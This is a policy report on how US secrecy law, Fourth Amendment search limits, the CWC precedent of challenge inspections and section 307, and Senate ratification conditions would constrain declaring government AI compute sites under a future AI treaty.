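# Domestic legal and secrecy obstacles to declaring government AI facilities under treaty

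## What a compute declaration would ask, and where domestic law intervenes

Arms control treaties commonly require each member state to declare its holdings of a dangerous technology and to let foreign inspectors check the declaration. Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for AI compute, meaning the advanced chips that train and run large AI models and the data centres that house them. Some of those data centres belong to nuclear weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and armed forces, or serve them under contract. Domestic law restricts what officials may tell foreigners about such sites. In the United States, it also limits the government's power to make private owners admit inspectors.

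The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so their laws matter most. No treaty of this kind exists for AI, and the best evidence of how American law would treat one comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which brought foreign inspectors into American chemical plants. The statutes that Congress passed for the CWC and the conditions that the Senate set do not apply to AI, but a president who negotiated an AI treaty should expect Congress to insist on many of the same terms.

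### Declarations and inspections

The CWC, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 parties include the United States and China. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs the inspectors.

Each party files declarations, which are formal reports of the items and sites the treaty covers. Under the CWC, these include weapons stocks and the plants that made them. They also include ordinary factories that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, because some ingredients of nerve agents are also used to make pesticides and plastics. Similarly, a data centre that trains a weather model can also train a model that a treaty forbids, and nobody can tell from outside the building which it is training.

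OPCW inspectors then make routine inspections of declared sites, comparing what they find with the state's declaration. These inspections would miss a site that a cheating state left off its declaration, so the CWC also provides for challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice visit to any place where it suspects a violation, declared or not. The host can still negotiate what the inspectors see once they arrive, an arrangement known as managed access.

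*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divides the problem for AI in the same way. One task is to check the declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale compute. The other is to establish that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres.

A published draft treaty already contains all three instruments. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, and who say plainly that they are not versed in international law. States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate and inventory their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. A new international agency would inspect those facilities. A challenge inspection would need a majority vote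 in a fifteen-member council, on which the United States and China would each hold a permanent seat but no veto. (Under the CWC the default runs the other way: the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it.)

Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections each raise a different legal problem for a government with secrets. A declaration requires an official to hand over information. A routine inspection lets foreign inspectors into buildings the state has chosen to declare, and a challenge inspection may extend that access to buildings it has chosen not to declare.

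### What a declaration would contain

Together, the proposals suggest that a declaration would need to give a site's location, owner, operator and power capacity, along with the type, number and use of its chips. None of the proposals includes a model form.

A declaration would start with the location of the chips, because everything else depends on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology method that states could start at once, in which each government reports where its chips are, and inspectors visit, count them and set up cameras to make sure none leave. It also describes an alternative in which each chip would prove its location remotely, for instance by how long it takes to answer servers around the world. That method might reveal only a chip's general location, which a secretive owner would prefer,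 but it probably needs chips that resist tampering better than current ones do.

A compute declaration should name the facility's owner and operator because someone has to be responsible for the reported figures and for letting inspectors in. Declarations of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) name both the site and the enterprise that runs it.

The chip count needs a common unit, since sites hold different chips. The draft treaty uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. States would convert other chips by a measure called total processing performance:

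TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. It is doubled because each step contains two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. The duty to declare would begin above sixteen H100-equivalents, or 253,440, which is hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count together if they were in the same place, had fast enough links between them, or shared workloads, so three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

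A threshold of sixteen is very low. Baker and colleagues cover only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and this difference may matter more to governments than anything else in the design. A defence ministry might have only a handful of sites to argue about if the threshold were in the thousands. At sixteen, it would have to list every supercomputer, as the drafters note, and also the small racks inside intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, each of which raises its own secrecy question. But there is a serious argument for a low threshold. Scher and Thiergart point out that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together over a network. A state that wanted to cheat would have every reason to work that way. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

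Power capacity is mostly a cross-check. If a site draws far more electricity than its declared chips need, its operator would have to explain why. Baker and colleagues would also install power meters, so that inspectors could estimate how much computing a site had done in total and compare the estimate with the work its operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would show what kind of work it was. The capacity figure also has intelligence value, because a rival could use it to estimate roughly how much computing a secret programme can do.

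Use is the hardest field for any government to fill in. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ to be reported before it starts. The report would include all the training code, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. The agency would keep this material from other states unless it found a violation. That promise helps a company that fears its competitors but helps a weapons laboratory much less, because the agency's own staff would include foreign nationals, and US secrecy law already restricts what officials may show them.

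These proposals would make it hard for a government to omit a site from its declaration unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors track chips from the factory rather than search for data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and hidden buildings are hard to find. If that system worked, chips that a government bought for a secret site would appear in the manufacturer's records but not at any declared site. The other side would then know roughly how much compute was missing.

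### Four kinds of facility

How much of this a government could lawfully report depends on who owns the site and who works there.

| Kind of facility | US example | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned and operated | The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah | Secrecy law |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that a private consortium runs for the Department of Energy | Secrecy law |
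| Privately owned, with capacity reserved for government | The separate cloud regions that Amazon runs for US intelligence agencies | Secrecy law and search law |
| Wholly private | A company's data centre that does no government work | Search law |

Search law hardly matters at a site the government owns. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches by the state, and a government that invites inspectors into its own building is not searching anyone else's property. The obstacle there is classified information, which officials have formally restricted because its disclosure could damage national security. The situation is largely the same when a contractor works at the site. The firm is on federal property under a federal contract, which can require it to admit visitors, and the penalties for disclosing secrets cover its employees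 as well as civil servants.

No official secret is at stake at a wholly private data centre, but the owner can refuse entry, and the government then needs a judge's warrant. The owner will also worry about trade secrets, which a statute can partly protect.

Privately owned sites with reserved capacity are the difficult case because both bodies of law apply. The company can object to a search, and the agency can object to disclosing what runs on the machines it rents. The size of the reservation may itself be secret. If so, the company could not lawfully complete its form, and an accurate count of the chips in the building would reveal the figure the agency wanted to protect.

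These categories come from American practice and fit China loosely. State-owned companies run much of China's commercial cloud computing, so government sites are harder to distinguish from private ones there.

### From signature to a filed declaration

In the United States a declaration is the last step of a long procedure, and the obstacles enter at different points along it.

1. The President signs the treaty. This obliges the country to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.
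2. The Senate consents by a two-thirds vote, and only then can the President ratify. The Senate may attach ratification conditions, which bind the President and can narrow what inspectors may do before any of them has arrived.
3. Both houses of Congress pass implementing legislation, because a promise between governments does not by itself make a company file a form. Warrants, penalties and the protection of business secrets come in here. So, in the case of the CWC, did a power for the President to refuse a challenge inspection.
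4. An agency writes the detailed rules. For chemical plants this was the Commerce Department. Companies can comment on drafts, and they can go to court over the result.
5. Agencies collect the data. Companies send in their forms, while each department compiles figures for its own sites.
6. Officials review the whole and release it to the treaty body. Classification enters at this point, field by field, since somebody with the legal authority to do so must approve the disclosure of anything secret.

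The steps can take years. The United States signed the CWC in January 1993, the Senate consented in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999. American companies' declarations reached the OPCW in 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force. On that record, the 120 days in the AI draft look unrealistic for private sites.

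The US government declared its own chemical weapons stockpile in 1997, without waiting for the statute, because it needed no new law to report its own property. It should not need a new law to declare government-owned computing sites either, although secrecy law may keep them off the list.

A president could also avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty, which would remove the second step and its conditions. Most of the difficulty would remain, because the agreement would not repeal the secrecy statutes or give inspectors a right to enter private buildings.

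### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

Neither the United States nor China has a binding duty to declare AI compute to the other or to any international body. Nothing the two governments have announced from their talks would create one.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the countries would establish a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"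 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The expected agenda for the November US-China AI talks did not include data centres. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators and listed common grades of AI risk, rules for notifying incidents, and a larger role for other countries. Notifying incidents, like making a declaration, would mean telling a rival unwelcome things about systems on one's own soil. But it would cover events, and a state could comply fully without revealing where its chips are. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected an exchange of practices for testing models before release. It also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable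 future".

The US-China talks in November produced statements but no agreed text. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that officials had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said on 20 November that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting contained this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that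 neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This understanding comes closer to government AI facilities than anything else the two sides have discussed, but to monitor it properly, inspectors would probably need access to the military systems that both countries guard most closely.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the 27th as the confirmed date. But in December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying South China Morning Post reporting, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. At the Hong Kong forum it covered, Gong Ke, head of a Chinese AI strategy institute, said the two governments still needed to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents to report.

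## Challenge inspections and the President's right to refuse them

Challenge inspections worry governments that have secrets more than any other part of the CWC does, because another country chooses the site. The treaty gives the host country no right to refuse an inspection, but in 1998 Congress gave the President that right in one sentence of the statute implementing the treaty. That sentence applies only to the CWC. Under an AI treaty, a rival would want inspectors to see government computing sites that the United States had not declared, and Congress would probably want the President to have the same power to refuse.

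### From "no right of refusal" to managed access

The United States had itself proposed the strictest version of challenge inspections. On 18 April 1984, Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty, CD/500, to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where states negotiated the CWC. He wanted inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Under an "open invitation", states would have agreed in advance to open their military sites to inspectors at short notice. The arms control analyst Amy Smithson wrote in her 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* that the idea shocked other governments. In 1984 states checked each other's compliance from a distance, with satellites and spies, and the Americans and Soviets had not yet made even a routine inspection of each other's weapons sites.

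Moscow dismissed the draft immediately, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, but negotiators later used it as the basis of their working text. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. The United States had risked little by proposing them while the Soviet Union seemed certain to refuse, but now American officials had to consider what foreign inspectors would find at American sites.

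By May 1991 the United States seemed to be retreating towards the British idea of managed access, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*. Under managed access, a host could cover sensitive equipment or admit inspectors only to randomly chosen parts of a building. That month President Bush promised to destroy the whole American chemical stockpile once the treaty took effect, which removed one obstacle to an agreement. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, still listed the conduct of challenge inspections among the unresolved issues.

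By mid-August the United States had formally proposed looser rules, with Britain, Australia and Japan as co-sponsors. The Los Angeles Times reported that France and Canada led the opposition, with support from most developed countries. China and most developing countries wanted even looser rules. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution complained that the man who had demanded unlimited inspections in 1984 was now arguing against intrusive ones.

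Officials in Washington certainly feared for secret programmes during these years, though the public evidence does not tie that fear directly to the 1991 decision. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) gives the best account of it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had analysed mock inspections at factories and at sensitive government sites, including nuclear and rocket-motor plants, and found that inspectors could readily learn classified information. In one experiment, analysis of samples taken only from the outside of a rocket-propellant plant revealed classified ingredients of the fuel.

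A government working group drew on the Livermore study in 1992, when it advised the National Security Council on the draft treaty. It concluded that the United States could manage challenge inspections at sites with no connection to chemical weapons, but "only with great difficulty and security costs". How well the host managed access would decide the outcome. Companies had similar worries. In a trial at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in September 1990, an engineer with orders to spy worked out some of the production process from looking around and reading plant records. (Officials replied that he had spent two and a half days doing nothing else, under looser supervision than a real inspector would get.)

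The final text reflects both US aims. American negotiators worked to make US inspection requests hard for other states to block. When those states asked for protection against malicious requests, the Americans answered that managed access would provide it.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the CWC creates the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the procedure. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. It must describe the suspected violation and the basis for its suspicion, but it can withhold the location until shortly before the inspectors travel. The Council then has twelve hours to block the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking it takes 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the host may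 vote.

In the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the remaining deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The table lists the deadlines for an undeclared site.

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives and informs the host of its mandate |
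| By hour 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter, and the team takes over the watch on exits |
| By hour 108 | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| Within 84 hours of gaining access | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to more time |

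Most of the delay comes from the perimeter talks. The requesting state draws a line around the area it wants to inspect, at least ten metres outside any building and without cutting through existing security fences. If the host objects, it can propose a line further out, but that line must enclose the whole requested area. The two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they still disagree, the host's line becomes final, but the host must in any case admit the team to the area first requested by hour 108.

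In the meantime, the inspectors can film the exits and check departing vehicles, although people and private cars are exempt. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to fifty metres wide outside the line. The host cannot negotiate this sampling away.

None of the inspectors may be a national of the host or of the requesting state, but the requesting state may ask to send an observer. If the host refuses, the refusal is recorded in the final report. If the host agrees, it must let the observer come as far as the perimeter, but it decides how much the observer sees inside. If an AI treaty copied these rules and China requested an inspection of an American laboratory, no Chinese inspectors would enter the building, though a Chinese observer might come to the perimeter.

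Under the CWC, five days can pass between the first notice of a challenge inspection and the inspectors' entry to an undeclared site. Most declared sites must open much sooner because their perimeter is already on file. The host has 24 hours to bring the team there and three more hours for a briefing. A government could therefore gain more than three extra days to prepare a secret site by not declaring it. This delay is tolerable for chemical weapons, since nerve agents and their breakdown products are hard to remove completely. But the operator of a data centre could stop a forbidden training run in minutes and delete the files well before the fifth day, so inspectors under an AI treaty that copied the CWC's timetable would lose most of the evidence.

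### What the host may withhold

The host must provide access once the deadline passes, but it negotiates how much. This is managed access in the CWC's sense, which four paragraphs of Part X define.

The first of paragraph 41's two protections concerns constitutional law. The host must provide "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties it has on property rights and on searches and seizures. American negotiators needed this because the government cannot simply order a private owner to admit inspectors, and Congress later required a criminal search warrant where an owner withholds consent. The US government's commentary, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, concludes that the United States would not violate the treaty if the Fourth Amendment forced it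 to limit access.

The second protection is the host's right to take any measures necessary to protect national security. A host may not use either protection to conceal a violation. American officials read this to mean that the host needs a legitimate reason for withholding something but does not have to disclose the reason. That rule is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot easily tell whether a secret is legitimate.

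Paragraph 48 lists measures a host may use. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances, or let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose. In exceptional cases it can admit a single inspector to part of the site. The list is not exhaustive, and the treaty does not define a "sensitive installation", so the host can interpret the term broadly. Two of the seven listed measures deal with computers, which are incidental at a chemical plant but would be the object of the inspection at an AI site.

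Paragraphs 42 and 49 require a host that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. The host must also try to show that whatever it kept from view has nothing to do with the suspected violation. If inspectors suspected that a hangar holding a secret aircraft contained nerve agent, the host could cover the aircraft, let one inspector look in from the doorway, and permit tests for listed chemicals only. This would reduce the doubt while keeping the aircraft secret. The host does not have to succeed in settling the concern, but the final report must assess how far it cooperated.

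British experience suggests that this can work. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported the lessons that John Walker of the Foreign Office drew from trial inspections at British government sites. The first was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the host prepares carefully. However, these were exercises in which nobody was trying to hide a violation.

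American officials were less accommodating, telling the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that access to portions of certain US facilities "would be unacceptable for national-security reasons". They said they would close such areas only as a last resort, and would then offer another way to resolve the concern. The committee concluded that the treaty effectively let the United States deny access to much or even all of a facility. The host would still have to receive the team, let it work at the perimeter and try to answer the accusation.

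### Section 307

Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (22 U.S.C. § 6727) removes those remaining duties as a matter of American law. It lets the President turn down an inspection of any American facility if he decides that the visit "may pose a threat" to national security. Its opening phrase adds that a refusal must be consistent with the aim of getting rid of chemical weapons.

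Section 307's wording is looser than the treaty's at almost every point. Paragraph 41 permits measures that are *necessary* to protect national security, whereas section 307 requires only that the inspection *may* pose a threat, which is true of nearly any foreign visit to a military site. Managed access limits what inspectors see after they arrive, but section 307 lets the President prevent the visit without having to offer another way to settle the concern. He makes this decision himself, without a judge, and can apply it to any facility, declared or not. Read literally, the clause also covers routine inspections.

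The opening phrase is the only limit on the President's right to refuse, and it is weak because it refers to the treaty's aim rather than its terms. A president who wanted to honour the treaty could rely on that phrase and refuse only plainly abusive requests, but the sentence does not require him to.

The preceding section makes it unlawful for any person to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection. A company could therefore be breaking the law by refusing inspectors entry to a site where the President could refuse them.

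### The case against the clause, and the case for it

Before the proposal became law, Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, Winter 1998) that it "directly contradicts the obligation" to accept challenge inspections at any time and place on US territory. The government's own commentary likewise describes the duty to permit a challenge inspection as unconditional, and contrasts the CWC with the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which did allow refusals.

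She also thought the clause unnecessary. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules, and the treaty already protected secrets. Her main practical worry was that other countries would copy the exemption and refuse inspections that the United States had asked for. She made the same prediction about the Senate's ban on sending samples abroad for analysis.

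Some evidence suggests that states respond in kind. After Congress passed the Act, Smithson reported that Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States declared its chemical industry. Those governments had a concrete grievance, the late US declaration, and might not have reacted as strongly to an unused power.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report contains much of the case for the clause. It predates section 307 by four years, so it records concerns that a refusal power would address rather than the arguments of the clause's sponsors. One concern was that the OPCW's Executive Council offered the United States little protection. The United States had insisted on making inspection requests hard to block, and it could hardly expect 31 other governments to block an abusive request against it.

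The committee's more persuasive argument was that some classified or commercial information would probably be lost, at least through monitoring at the perimeter. Managed access protects the inside of a site, but inspectors have a right to take samples outside it, and the rocket-fuel experiment had shown what such samples might reveal. A host can reduce the risk by proposing a wider perimeter, but only refusing the inspection would remove it. Soil samples from a data centre would reveal little, but a trained observer might be able to estimate how much computing it does from its power lines and cooling equipment.

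Still, the committee did not ask for a power to refuse. It wanted the OPCW to have effective rules against disclosure by its staff, and it was satisfied that the executive branch was taking all reasonable steps to protect classified information. The Defense Department's inspection agency had by then run at least 118 field exercises and mock inspections to prepare for the treaty. Officials conceded that some risk would always remain but were confident they could handle it.

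Smithson is right that a refusal under section 307 would violate the text of the treaty. The treaty allows a host to close nearly everything, but the host must still admit the team to the perimeter and offer an alternative to the access it refuses. The Act doesn't require the President to do either, so it would not be a good defence for supporters of the clause to say that it merely names the person who decides what to close.

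### Why the statute would not excuse a refusal

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The United States signed the convention in 1970 and never ratified it, but the rule also binds states as customary international law. Without this rule, any legislature could cancel its country's duties under a treaty while the country went on claiming its rights under it.

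American courts treat statutes and treaties as equals and apply the later one when the two conflict. The Senate consented to the CWC in 1997 and Congress passed section 307 in 1998, so a court would very likely uphold the President's refusal of an inspection, even though the refusal would violate international law.

Section 307 allows the President to refuse an inspection but does not require it, so the United States can keep the statute and still comply with the treaty as long as no president invokes it. A breach would probably begin only when a president actually refused an inspection.

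Unlike the President's right of refusal, Fourth Amendment limits have a basis in the CWC, because the negotiators wrote constitutional limits into paragraph 41. If a judge declined to issue a warrant, the United States could cite the treaty itself. The same paragraph protects national security, but only as part of managed access. The United States could not have added a right of refusal when it ratified the CWC, because the treaty does not permit reservations to its articles.

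A refusal would have modest formal consequences. The Executive Council could ask the United States to remedy the problem by a deadline. If it did not, the treaty's full membership could suspend some of its rights under the treaty. The Executive Council could also take a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The political damage might be greater, because many governments would assume that the United States was hiding something.

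### The record so far

No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2002, five years after the treaty took effect, according to Tucker. Yet the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In January 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, called challenge inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool", but the United States did not request one of Iran.

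By 2013, no member state had yet requested a challenge inspection. In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, credited this to trust between the member states, but the accusations of 2002 make his explanation difficult to accept. Tucker attributed it to the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

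No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since 2013 either, although the evidence for the most recent years is thinner. Governments that suspected chemical attacks in Syria, in Salisbury in 2018 and on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 used other OPCW procedures. A request would also be hard to keep secret, because it goes to all 41 members of the Executive Council at once.

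No president can have refused a challenge inspection in the United States if nobody has requested one. Section 307 might also cover routine inspections, but there is no known case of it being used against one. American officials have hindered inspections in smaller ways that did not require section 307. Smithson described an early inspection to which the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their hosts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop, because it would not have been approved equipment. Officials also refused to let inspectors weigh containers of chemical agent, citing safety, although industry routinely weighs similar containers.

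It is unclear whether any other country has enacted a similar clause. No example is well known, but the laws implementing the treaty are written in many languages, and a discretionary power can be easy to miss in a statute on inspections.

### What an unused power can prove

Section 307 is good evidence of what Congress will demand. Although the treaty ruled out refusals and the executive branch had told the Senate that managed access would suffice, Congress gave the President the power to refuse inspections. A future Congress would have at least as much reason to do so for AI, because a challenge inspection could reach computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency.

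The CWC also kept gaining members despite the clause. It had 125 parties in mid-1999, according to Smithson, and has 193 now. Governments were evidently willing to join a treaty whose most powerful member had reserved a right in its own law to refuse challenge inspections. They may not have minded because they never expected to request an inspection in the United States.

The lack of challenge inspection requests since 1998 leaves open whether a president would use the power to refuse one, whether other countries would retaliate if he did, and whether the clause has weakened the treaty. Some governments may have decided against a request because they expected a refusal, but Tucker's reasons would also explain the lack of requests, as would successful deterrence of cheating. Smithson's prediction that other countries would refuse American requests remains untested because the United States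 has not made any.

The CWC's record may be a poor guide to how often the question would arise under an AI treaty. The AI draft described earlier would give neither the United States nor China a veto over challenge inspections. If Congress copied section 307 for the AI treaty, the President would in practice regain a veto over inspections on American soil. Chinese negotiators could read the statute, and they would have little reason to give inspectors better access to China's own undeclared sites.

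## The Senate's conditions and the delay in putting the treaty into US law

Congress twice changed what the CWC would mean inside the United States. On 24 April 1997, the Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. In October 1998, both houses passed the implementing statute that contains section 307. American companies' declarations followed only in 2000, which left the United States in breach of the treaty for about three years.

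### How a condition binds the President

The Senate consents to a treaty through a resolution of ratification. It cannot rewrite a treaty that other governments have signed, but it can set the terms on which the President may ratify. Some terms, called reservations, change the country's obligations to the other parties. Others, called ratification conditions, apply domestically and set out what the President must do or certify. He can avoid them only by not ratifying the treaty.

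Article XXII of the CWC forbids reservations to the treaty's articles and allows them to its annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's purpose, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) explained. The resolution that the U.S. Senate (1997) passed therefore relied on conditions, "which shall be binding upon the President". Condition 1 required him to tell every other party that the Senate kept its right to make reservations despite Article XXII, although it made none. Condition 17 urged American negotiators not to accept such a ban in future treaties. If the drafters of an AI treaty banned reservations to stop states from exempting military sites, some senators would probably object to the ban before they considered the treaty's substance.

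President Clinton accepted all 28 conditions. In a message reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), he promised to implement them "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities", which he said no condition could alter. The Senate had the most leverage before ratification, because several conditions required him to make certifications before he could ratify the treaty. He made those certifications on 25 April in the White House's *Message from the President of the United States* (1997) and ratified the treaty the same day.

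Conditions that depend on the President's later judgement bind him much less. Under Condition 13, he "shall" urgently seek a challenge inspection if he determines there is persuasive information of a violation that threatens US national security. A public accusation, such as those against Iran, need not amount to a formal determination, so a president could avoid the duty by not making that determination.

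### The price of 67 votes

A year earlier, in 1996, the Foreign Relations Committee had recommended consent with seven conditions and eleven declarations, but the treaty's supporters postponed the Senate vote that September because they were not sure of winning it, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress (Bowman 2002).

In January 1997 Clinton and the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, agreed on a process for dealing with Republican objections. Clinton's national security adviser met a task force of nine senators for about 30 hours. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Joe Biden, its senior Democrat, then led another 28 hours of talks. On 15 April, Biden sent every senator a list of 23 agreed conditions.

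Two days later there were 28 conditions. The new ones dealt with leaks of business information, the analysis of samples abroad, a cap on American dues, riot-control agents such as tear gas, and search warrants. Most of these limit what inspectors can do in the United States or punish the OPCW for what the inspectors do there. The administration agreed to them less than two weeks before the treaty took effect on 29 April. It wanted to ratify by then so that the United States would be an original party.

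Opponents proposed five more conditions, and the Senate struck out each by a separate vote. A supporter of the treaty said in the debate (Congressional Record, 1997) that four of them required certifications the President could not give by 29 April, if ever. One of the four would have made him certify that Russia had ratified the treaty and ended all its chemical weapons activity. The fifth condition would have made the United States reject inspectors from certain countries. For an AI treaty, a similar proposal to reject Chinese inspectors seems very likely.

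The treaty received 74 votes, only seven more than the 67 it needed with all 100 senators present. Tucker wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that the Clinton administration had also accepted the implementing statute's exemptions as part of its deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. The administration could hardly ask Congress to remove them afterwards.

### Five conditions and their likely AI counterparts

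No AI treaty has reached the Senate, so the AI counterparts below are inferences from the wording of the CWC conditions and the reasons for them.

Condition 5 bars the President from giving US intelligence to the OPCW until he certifies that the Director of Central Intelligence has put safeguards in place. Officials must remove anything that could reveal a source, obtain approval from across the intelligence agencies, and determine that a leak would do no more than minimal damage. The Director can waive these rules only for vital national security interests, and must do so separately for each document or occasion. The Senate might attach the same rules to an AI treaty, where they would cover evidence about hidden data centres in China that the United States would need to share when it requested a challenge inspection. The Senate could go further and apply the minimal-damage test to America's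 own declarations. The National Security Agency could then probably not report how many chips it has in Utah, since officials classify such numbers because disclosing them could do damage.

Under Condition 12, nothing in the treaty requires or authorises action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". This changed little in US law because the Supreme Court had already held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The last phrase matters more to other governments, because it means that only the United States decides what the Constitution prohibits. The Senate would probably attach the same condition to an AI treaty, perhaps word for word. A company might argue, for example, that handing its training code to foreign inspectors takes its property without compensation. The condition would give less protection to a government-owned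 site.

Under Condition 16, the President must notify Congress within 30 days if he finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed an American firm's confidential information and caused the firm a loss. The OPCW's Director-General then has about nine months to waive the employee's legal immunity. If he does not, the United States withholds half its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until he waives it or the firm is satisfied.

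The 1998 Act went further than condition 16, in provisions printed in the US Code beside the White House's *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999). A firm can sue the United States for the loss of its secrets. Once the firm has made a plausible case that an inspector took or disclosed them, the government must disprove it. If a foreign government knowingly helped with the leak, the President must impose sanctions on that country for at least five years, but can waive them on national security grounds. Bowman reported criticism that the Act required too little proof from claimants and could encourage unfounded claims.

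An AI counterpart of condition 16 would presumably cover training code, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and perhaps the layout of a chip cluster. Losses from a leak could be far larger than for a chemical process, since a leading AI company might value one set of weights in the billions of dollars. Such a condition would not protect a weapons laboratory, because condition 16 deals with business information and the harm from a leaked state secret is not commercial. The Senate would have to write a new condition for classified information, and withholding dues would be a weak penalty for leaking it.

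Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. The treaty lets the OPCW send samples to laboratories it has approved in other countries, so of the Senate's conditions this one comes closest to being a reservation in effect. Smithson argued in Issues in Science and Technology that inspectors would rarely need outside analysis because they carry their own equipment, but that when they did, the results might settle whether a country had cheated.

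The inferred AI counterpart of condition 18 is a ban on sending chip logs (records of what a chip has done and when) abroad. The ban might also cover power-meter readings and copies of training code. It would do more harm than the chemical version, because an AI inspection might consist mainly of analysing such records, and a brief visit would leave little time for that. Inspectors could still analyse the records in a secure room in the United States, using equipment both sides had checked. But China would surely demand the same arrangement, and American experts would then have to study Chinese logs inside China, on premises the Chinese government controlled.

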